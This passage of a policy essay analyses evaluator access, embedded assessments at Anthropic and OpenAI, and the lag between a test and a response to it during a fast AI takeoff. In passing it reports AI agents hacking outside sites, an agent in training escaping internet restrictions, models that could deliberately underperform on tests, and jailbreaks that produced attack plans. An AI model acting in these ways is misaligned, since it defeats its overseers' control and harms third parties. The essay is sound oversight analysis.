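The team also has to build quickly. If a set of tests takes five months to build and lasts four, even a skilled team falls behind. To keep up, it would have to adapt old tests, as AISI plans to do with Zero Energy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the next version will isolate parts of the network better and have two starting points, one inside and one outside.

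Now suppose the government cancels the programme after three years. The contractors' last set of tests is useless within a year. The team disperses, but for another two years its former members could return in an emergency, as LawAI's proposal for surge capacity envisages. The money spent on the team therefore buys an option, because the government keeps some ability to act after the programme ends.

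### What to buy for later

Testing this month's model measures current capabilities. Tasks written at the level of today's best models serve the same purpose, since they are most informative now and will be nearly worthless in a year or so. Spending on people, methods, secure systems that accept new tasks, and rights to test models that don't exist yet creates an option to evaluate future models.

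Evaluation results form a record of lasting value if evaluators keep collecting them. METR could judge Sol partly because it had years of earlier results to compare it with. To keep such a record usable when the tests change, evaluators need to run the new tests on old models too, so developers would have to keep those models available.

Tests that every current model fails also have option value, since they reveal little now but may be informative later. FrontierMath Erdős is nearly such a test. Epoch AI announced it in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* on 1 September 2026, the same month that OpenAI declared Tier 4 saturated. It consists of 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled by August, and the AI must prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with $300 to spend on each problem.

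AISI thought Zero Energy was such a reserve, but the first suitable model it tried used it up. Evaluators who want tests that still work in a fast takeoff should therefore aim well beyond what they expect to need. At the pace of 2026, enough of the capacity lasts to make the option worth holding, provided somebody pays for new tests every year. If ability doubled every month, evaluators would have to rely mostly on existing tests and on people who could adapt them in weeks.

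## Whether evaluators have a right to test or only permission

Even a team that can adapt its tests in a week can't exercise the option without access to the models. Suppose the farmer's neighbour could cancel their contract whenever he liked. He would cancel it as soon as the new road raised the field's value, so she would lose her option just when she wanted to use it. Most evaluators in 2026 are in a similar position, because they test with the developer's permission.

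Permission still has some value. The neighbour might keep his word if he had given it in front of the whole village, or if he hoped to do business with the farmer again. Developers have also made their promises in public, and would face consequences for breaking them. The value of an evaluator's access depends largely on whether those consequences would still deter a developer during a takeoff.

### Five levels of access

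| Level | What evaluators can do | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the released model as any customer can | The developer, unless people can download the model |
| Early access | Test a nearly finished model before release | The developer, perhaps at its government's request |
| Deeper technical access | Test versions with fewer safeguards, or read the model's reasoning | The developer, perhaps at its government's request |
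| Employee-like access | Work inside the company, study training and internal use, and talk to staff | The developer, within the terms of a contract |
| Statutory power of inspection | Demand access, with a penalty for refusal | A legislature or a court |

Deeper access isn't always harder to revoke. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen that METR ran with "no company involvement". METR could do this because the makers had published the models' weights, the numbers that define a trained model. Nobody can take back a downloaded copy, but this access begins only after release.

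Early access began informally. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had piloted pre-release tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, but had no formal arrangements or commitments from them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes much deeper access for some outsiders. For GPT-5, testers in biology and hacking received versions with and without safeguards. Several organisations could read the model's reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

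Under its contracts with evaluators, OpenAI reviewed and approved publications for accuracy as well as confidentiality. One contract excerpt counts an evaluator's own findings as OpenAI's confidential information if they came from using a model that OpenAI hasn't released by the time of publication. Under that clause, an evaluator who found something alarming in a model that OpenAI kept for its own use would need OpenAI's consent to tell anyone. In a takeoff inside one company, the company might well never release its most important models.

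Employee-like access is meant to cover such models while a company uses them internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and an evaluator can't learn about those procedures by questioning the model from outside.

### How AISI lost and regained access

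AISI's experience in autumn 2026 shows that skill does little to protect an evaluator's access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without letting AISI test it first, though American bodies had access. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

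On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so the policy may sometimes delay British testing without preventing it. Neither company had answered ITPro's request for confirmation when ITPro published its report.

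In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name all of them, and ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. According to The Indian Express, he said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". By 1 December, AISI had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its Zero Energy network.

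AISI had the same staff and tests throughout. It lost access because a developer, and reportedly a foreign government, decided it should, and it regained access after talks with them. More funding for AISI would not give the British government power over either. The interruption probably did little lasting damage, since Narayan's announcement came less than five weeks after the launches of 22 September. But a five-week interruption would cover most of a six-week takeoff. The White House would also have stronger reasons to keep a model secret if that model were rapidly improving its successors.

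### From the September pledges to the first contracts

On 12 September, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

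In private negotiations, the companies were less generous at first. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for employees to watch the evaluators work, and another would have stopped anyone embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

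Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that the evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied that it sought to approve the full text of reports. It said that it removed confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions.

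These disputes are hard to avoid because some trade secrets are also evidence about safety. An evaluator who wants to report that a training method taught a model to deceive people may have to describe the method, and the developer may reasonably want to hide it from competitors. A neutral third party could decide what to publish, but under a private contract the developer usually decides.

### METR at Anthropic

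Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six evaluators have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (trying to make models behave as their developers intend).

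The evaluators can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company says it will generally try to share such details when a risk assessment really needs them, after internal approval. METR employees who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

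Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information. METR had shown some independence before this agreement. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic still gave METR its deepest access five months later.

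METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, is in the lowest. SecureBio has a narrow task and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic has said it would consider moving SecureBio up after this review, which gives SecureBio a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

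UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. For a takeoff, the most important difference is that bank examiners have legal powers. A bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't dismiss them for asking awkward questions.

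### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo's task is the most precisely defined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

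| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims, for agreed models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk as they would to colleagues | OpenAI selects the staff, and Apollo can suggest names |
| What the developer can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and, in most cases, model architecture | Information whose release would be technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to intellectual property |
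| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information that Apollo can explain |

The two sets of publication terms are more alike than the other terms. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it can remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects readers' ability to judge the conclusion. These terms are a big improvement on the 2025 contract terms, which required OpenAI's approval before publication.

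The rules on conversations with staff are much tighter at OpenAI. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from records it is entitled to see. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers would not learn that the monitoring had been off.

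At OpenAI, METR mainly looks for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. METR can sample versions of the model from different points in the run, examine its recorded attempts at tasks, and choose its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of the system that monitors agents.

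Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, working with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though the firm will also publish findings. Goodfire's work could make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to outside inspection.

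### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics quickly pointed out that this was less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the promise an "awkward overpromise". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's Slack. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, which might deter employees with serious worries from making contact.

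OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can use an existing process to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assessment, said the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging safety claims.

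There were indeed no standards, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had also said in September. But Anthropic gave METR broader access a month before OpenAI announced its terms, so the lack of standards can't fully explain OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had proposed that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. By that measure, OpenAI hasn't yet kept its promise.

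Mowshowitz (2026) reaches a similar verdict in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but welcomes the programme, because nobody had forced OpenAI to admit anyone and the four assessors are credible. Four months inside the company is also far longer than the six days the July investigators had. The narrow scope would worry me more if the assessors had to hide it.

OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn which questions Apollo couldn't investigate.

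A narrow scope still makes it harder to find unexpected problems, such as the falsified records that the July investigators discovered near the end of their last visit. In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

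### What the law guarantees

The European Union has the clearest legal right to test. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check that its maker is complying with the Act, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to test it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company that refuses access. The fine can be up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

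A company with a turnover of €50 billion would face a maximum fine of €1.5 billion. That would deter most companies in ordinary times, but one that expected a decisive lead over its rivals within weeks might prefer to pay. The Act also mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, so it may not reach a model that an American developer uses only for its own research.

Few other places have anything similar. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions it identifies were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. The paper also discusses Anton Leicht's argument that even the EU's enforcement against frontier developers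 is politically fragile. The American government's reported request about AISI makes this more plausible, since that government might object just as strongly to European inspectors.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which OpenAI does in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but the law doesn't require them to give evaluators access. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. A court can order a company to hand over records, but lawsuits usually take far longer than a takeoff lasting months.

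The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed in September, is voluntary. The companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of keeping that pledge. Mowshowitz thinks these agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord, even though they fall short of Altman's promise. If he is right, a company can satisfy the Accord while choosing its own evaluators and deciding which of its staff they may meet.

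### Access during a takeoff of months

Anthropic embedded a METR team 33 days after its pledge. OpenAI took 65 days to reach its agreements, and Apollo didn't say when its pilot would start, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Both companies were dealing with existing evaluators they had worked with before. In a six-week takeoff, a 33-day negotiation would leave nine days for testing, and a 65-day negotiation would end more than three weeks after the takeoff did.

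A six-month takeoff leaves more time. If access takes 65 days to arrange and the decision lag is two months, effective action comes after a little over four months. But if the developer then withdraws access before the test is finished, and restoring it takes another 65 days, action comes after more than six months. Apollo's pilot was agreed for four months, so if a six-month takeoff began on its first day, the pilot would end two months before the takeoff did.

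Developers would also have more reason to restrict access during a takeoff, because their training methods and any other secrets an evaluator could leak would become more valuable. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo already allows OpenAI to withhold information on grounds of security or intellectual property. Both grounds would cover more material as the takeoff progressed, so OpenAI could show evaluators less and less without breaching the agreement.

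AISI's access looks the most fragile, because it depends on American companies and, in practice, also on the American government. METR's position at Anthropic is stronger, since its team is already inside and Anthropic would have to break a prominent public promise to remove it. The EU's right is the hardest to withdraw but may be the slowest to use, because the Commission must consult representatives of the member states before it evaluates a model, and a company could contest the Commission's demands.

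The worked model gives a rough idea of how reliable access has to be. Suppose misleading tests do 1 unit of harm on average, which cancels the 1 unit assumed for the other uses, and let a be the chance that evaluators still have access in a fast takeoff. The average advantage of building now is then 4a − 1.2 units, so building is worthwhile if a is above 30%. Permission can therefore justify the investment even if it is much less reliable than a right. However, a record of good access in calmer years may overstate the chance of keeping it during the takeoff.

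Better contracts could improve evaluators' chances. An agreement could renew automatically unless the developer gave 90 days' public notice, which would cover half of a six-month takeoff. It could also let evaluators announce immediately when a developer reduces their access. Outsiders would then learn of the change within a day, though they might not know whether the developer was hiding a danger or protecting a trade secret.

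## Who can act on a test result, and how fast

Evaluators who keep their access still need somebody to act on what they find, just as the farmer gains nothing from an unbreakable contract if she never buys the field. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates several oversight systems on whether outsiders can correct or halt the technology. It rates the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can recall a medical device or order changes to it, as "strong" and AISI, which has no such powers, as "failing".

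### From the test to the response

The decision lag has five steps, and the first, running the test, can be the shortest. Evaluators must then work out what the result means and report it to someone with power, who must decide what to do and carry out the decision.

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried to obtain attack plans from Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Its investigators got past each platform's safeguards in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. They then checked the plans using research, surveillance and expert advice, and judged them largely viable. The GAO dated its report 16 October, nearly four months after the end of spring, and published it 33 days later. By then the models it had tested were well behind the best available. Homeland Security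 Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* lists them as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the audit, promised an early hearing in the next Congress.

The response to Claude Fable 5 was much faster. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Amazon's researchers reportedly found a jailbreak (a way past the model's safeguards), and on 12 June the American government barred foreign nationals from using the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everybody.

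These cases, and some from earlier sections, give a rough range for each step.

| Step | A quick example | A slow example |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test | Half a day (GAO, for each platform) | 28 days (the 20 business days in AEF-1) |
| Interpret the result | 1 day (OpenAI connecting July's alert to the Hugging Face attack) | 18 days (the outside investigation of the same attack) |
| Report it | 3 days at most after release (Amazon's warning about Fable) | 33 days (GAO's finished report to its publication) |
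| Decide | 5 days at most (OpenAI stopping its research model in July) | 25 days (OpenAI judging how dangerous GPT-6 Astra was at hacking) |
| Carry out | Immediately (Anthropic suspending Fable) | 18 days (repairs and talks before the government lifted its order) |

The quick examples add up to about 10 days and the slow ones to about four months, and the two months assumed in the worked model lie between them. A 10-day lag would fit within a three-week takeoff, while a four-month lag would fit within a six-month takeoff but not a six-week one.

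However, no single case combined all the quick steps, and the quick cases involved a break-in or a working jailbreak, which need little interpretation. A subtler result, such as a modest rise in how often a model deceives its users, is much more open to dispute and might take longer to interpret, while a fast takeoff would leave little time to do so.

Rules about when testing starts can also limit the time left for a response. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government new models 30 days before general release. A full 28-day evaluation would leave two days to interpret the result, report it and decide what to do. The order only requests access, so officials would need the developer's agreement or some other legal power to delay the release.

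### Has an outside evaluation ever stopped a model?

Some critics claim that no company has ever had to block, postpone or constrain a model because of an outside evaluation. They argue that evaluation makes sense only if regulations require outside audits and require action when an audit finds a danger, because otherwise developers are free to ignore the results. Some also think evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

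The Fable order is the best counterexample. An outsider found a weakness, and within days nobody could use the model. The government lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the requests involved. According to The Decoder, the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. The Miami Herald reported that, as part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give the government access to future frontier models before release and to share findings about jailbreaks quickly.

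This case is a weaker example of what dedicated evaluators can achieve. Amazon is a large company whose cloud service sells access to Fable, so it could probably get officials' attention more easily than a nonprofit could. The government also had to use export controls, which regulate what foreigners may obtain. These controls fit the problem poorly because an American could have misused the jailbreak too, and Anthropic could comply only by cutting off its American customers as well.

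Anthropic disputed the decision, arguing that probably no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks and that Fable's safeguards were substantially better than those of any earlier model. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, replied that Anthropic had judged Mythos 5, the version of Fable without strict safeguards, too dangerous to release publicly. If outsiders could easily remove Fable's safeguards, the government had reason to worry. Two days before the order, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had reported Amodei's call for the government to block models that fail safety standards. The dispute suggests that even people who agree on that principle need to settle in advance what counts as failing.

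One order can't show how often outside findings matter. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classed 211 as evidence of a credible hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of these met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, it found no specific and proportionate public response from the developer. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

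Developers responded to the other 25 significant findings with steps such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. So the claim that outside evaluation has never constrained a model is too strong, even without Fable. But the critics are nearly right that developers have never been obliged to act on outsiders' findings, since only one case in 211 was binding, or about half of 1%.

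The true response rate is probably higher than the 14% represented by these 25 findings, because the study counted only responses that a company had documented publicly and attributed to the finding. A developer that quietly fixed a weakness, or said it had "improved safeguards" without crediting anyone, would count as not responding. But a secret fix does little to help outsiders know whether the danger has gone.

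The worked model required a 30% chance of access if misleading tests do 1 unit of harm, but that figure assumed somebody would act on the warning. If *a* is the chance of access and *e* is the chance that somebody then acts in time, *a* × *e* has to be above 30%. Even with certain access, an *e* of 14% would be less than half of what is needed. If testing does no harm, *a* × *e* needs to be only 5%, so an *e* of 14% would be more than enough with certain access.

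A takeoff might make developers more willing to act, because the danger would be greater, or less willing, because they would lose more by delaying. We can't tell from past responses to milder findings which effect would be stronger.

### What developers did about their own findings

Developers have been more willing to stop or delay work over problems they found themselves or that their own agents caused. The table compares the main cases from 2026 with the Fable order.

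| Action | Who found the problem | Time from finding to action |
|---|---|---|
| The government restricted Fable 5 in June | Amazon's researchers, reportedly | Three days at most after release |
| OpenAI stopped its research model in July | Hugging Face noticed the attack, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents | 9 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and 5 after OpenAI made the connection |
| Anthropic paused some training and outside hacking tests in the summer | Anthropic disclosed the incidents | It announced the pause about a month after disclosing them |
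| OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's hacking functions in September | OpenAI | 25 days after its first warning |
| OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September | OpenAI | About 5 days |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September | OpenAI's internal tests | Unclear |
| Anthropic held back new models in the autumn | Anthropic | Unclear |

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped the research model and, as it announced on 18 August, paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents that became public in late July.

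The five days in July look less impressive if we count from the alarm of 27 June, after which OpenAI let the tests continue. The research model stayed in use for 28 days after that alarm. OpenAI had the authority to stop the tests throughout, and the delay came from how it interpreted the alarm. A body with more legal power would have avoided the delay only if it also understood what the agents were doing.

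OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra more cautiously. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the unreleased model's hacking ability had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in its safety policy. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, two days before it began the wider rollout, it classed the model as Critical and limited the full hacking functions to a small group of testers. AISI and SecureBio also tested Astra before release, but OpenAI made the classification itself.

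The response time for the September pause is harder to establish. On 20 September, an agent in training got around internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. But AP linked the wider pause to incidents from the summer, in which agents had probed American government websites. If AP was right, the response took weeks or months rather than five days.

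GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test result preventing a release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October but held it back because it did not reliably keep to its assigned tasks, as ITPro reported. GPT-6.2 Astra followed by early December, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. A two-month delay would matter a good deal in a six-month takeoff, provided the developer used it to fix the problem.

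Anthropic has also accepted commercial losses because of internal findings. It judged Claude Mythos too good at finding security flaws for general release, and Amodei later said that holding it back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei disclosed in November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one model.

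Internal testers see models earlier than outside testers do, and they work for the people who can stop a model. They also do most of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that 68% of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards were internal. These cases are therefore good evidence that tests can change decisions, but rather poor evidence that outside tests do.

Outsiders may have influenced some of the internal decisions without getting credit. Developers might test more thoroughly if they expect METR or AISI to repeat the tests, and public attention to the Hugging Face attack made it harder for OpenAI to carry on as before. But the public record doesn't establish whether a company would have acted differently without outside evaluators.

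### Deciding before the test

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated finding occurs. For example, a developer could promise that if a model completes AISI's 32-step simulated attack, it will give only vetted customers access until testers have failed to break the model's safeguards for three weeks. Once the model completes the attack, nobody has to debate what to do.

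In the 49-day example, deciding on a response and carrying it out took two weeks. If a commitment cut that to two days, effective action would come on day 37, five days before the end of a six-week takeoff instead of a week after it.

The commitment also makes the action harder to resist, because the developer chooses the threshold before it knows how much money a model could make. People can still dispute whether the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a definite classification of Astra, but it reduced the risk in the meantime by tightening controls at the first stage. In a fast takeoff, a trigger that requires only reasonable suspicion would be much more useful than one that requires proof, though it would also cause more unnecessary delays.

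A company can drop a voluntary commitment whenever it wants. Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Rost observes that when Anthropic revised the same policy in 2025, no outside body could object, demand reasons or impose consequences.

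The change matters most in a close race. Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a lead it considers significant. The old pledge would have applied in those conditions, although Anthropic might well have broken or rewritten it under pressure.

Even without the pledge, Anthropic delayed training later in the year. It moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the delay. The decision shows that a company can wait even when rivals are close. But no published finding triggered it, and Anthropic will decide for itself when its security and alignment work is good enough to resume training.

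Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that outsiders can't check that the delay happened because nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date. It adds that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing of 26 October. The author accepts that something probably moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's embedded team might be able to check the dates, which would be useful work for evaluators, though it doesn't involve testing a model.

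Anthropic has also adopted a rule that doesn't depend on a finding. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work. It wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Fourteen days is enough for quick tests and a quick response, but only half the time AEF-1 allows for a full evaluation. Sixty days would cover the full 49-day sequence.

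A compulsory wait could also slow the takeoff. If a takeoff needed six successive models, each built with the help of the one before, five waits of 60 days would stretch it from weeks to at least 300 days and make thorough testing useful again. The gain would be smaller if developers could make rapid progress with older models, or if a developer in another country ignored the rule.

### Do existing evaluators make a law easier?

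Defenders of evaluation argue that it makes regulation easier to write, in reply to critics who say it is pointless without regulation. Legislators are reluctant to require tests that nobody knows how to run. If competent evaluators already exist, Parliament or Congress only has to make voluntary testing compulsory and specify what follows from a bad result.

Recent proposals fit this reply. A draft of the Great American AI Act, which two members of the House of Representatives released in June, would require independent audits of frontier developers. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law whose five principles include compulsory testing and embedded evaluators. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would do the testing. Johnson reports that Amodei also suggested letting CAISSI, the renamed American testing body, decide when a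 pause is warranted. He would find it much harder to make these proposals if no such organisations existed.

Evaluators have also produced evidence that lawmakers can use. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Boise State Public Radio reported that the findings had raised concern about AI systems building their own successors, and that some people in the field were calling for regulation. Hassan promised a hearing as a direct result of the GAO's tests.

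This is evidence of influence on proposals, but so far there is much less evidence of influence on laws. Britain has had AISI since 2023 and still has no law requiring developers to let it test their models. The response to the Hugging Face breach suggests that accidents may do more than evaluators to persuade legislators. A law that requires tests may also not require anyone to act on the results. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's principle of testing and auditing but objects that neither necessarily has "any teeth".

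The history of American drug regulation suggests that evaluators help more with enforcing a law than with passing it. In 1962, Congress began requiring proof that new drugs worked, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad. The disaster was the main reason the law passed, but the FDA had been reviewing the safety of new drugs since 1938, so it already had staff and procedures to build on.

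If an AI accident produced a similar law next year, a country with experienced evaluators could begin compulsory tests within weeks. A country without them might need eight months, as Britain did, and a six-month takeoff would be over by then.

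## The objection that testing gives false reassurance

People who can act on a test result can also act on a misleading one. If a dangerous model passes a weak test, its developer may release it, or a government may drop a planned law, because they underestimate the danger. In the worked model, h is the average harm from such mistakes, and building early stops being worthwhile once h exceeds 3.8 units.

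### Why free information shouldn't hurt

Anyone making this objection has to answer a well-known theorem. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational decision-maker never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had anticipated the result decades earlier, as *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) recounts. Someone who has seen the evidence can still choose whatever she would have chosen without it, so on average looking can only help. *Don’t Look Now* (Ahmed and Salow) compares her to a government that sets taxes state by state, which must do at least as well as it would with one national rate because it could always pick the same rate everywhere.

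Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Releasing the model would bring the public £10 million if it is safe and cost £90 million if it isn't. Release would lose £10 million on average, so the government blocks it. It should allow a release only if the chance of danger is below 10%.

Now suppose the government has a free test that never raises a false alarm and catches 70% of dangerous models. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 are dangerous. The test misses 60 of them and passes all 800 safe ones, so 60 of the 860 models that pass, or 7%, are dangerous. If the test catches only 30%, it misses 140, and 15% of the models that pass are dangerous. In general, if d is the chance of danger before the test and s is the share of dangerous models the test catches, the chance of danger after a clean result is d(1 − s) / [d(1 − s) + (1 − d)].

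A government that knows which test it has will allow the release if the model passes the better test, and block it even if the model passes the weaker one. The weaker test is then useless but harmless, as Good's theorem implies. It does harm when the government mistakes it for the better test and allows the release, believing the risk is 7% when it is 15%.

| Situation | Decision after a clean result | Average outcome |
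|---|---|---|
| No test | Block (there is no result) | £0 |
| The test catches 70%, and the government knows it | Allow | £2.6 million gain |
| The test catches 30%, and the government knows it | Block | £0 |
| The test catches 30%, and the government thinks it catches 70% | Allow | £4.6 million loss |

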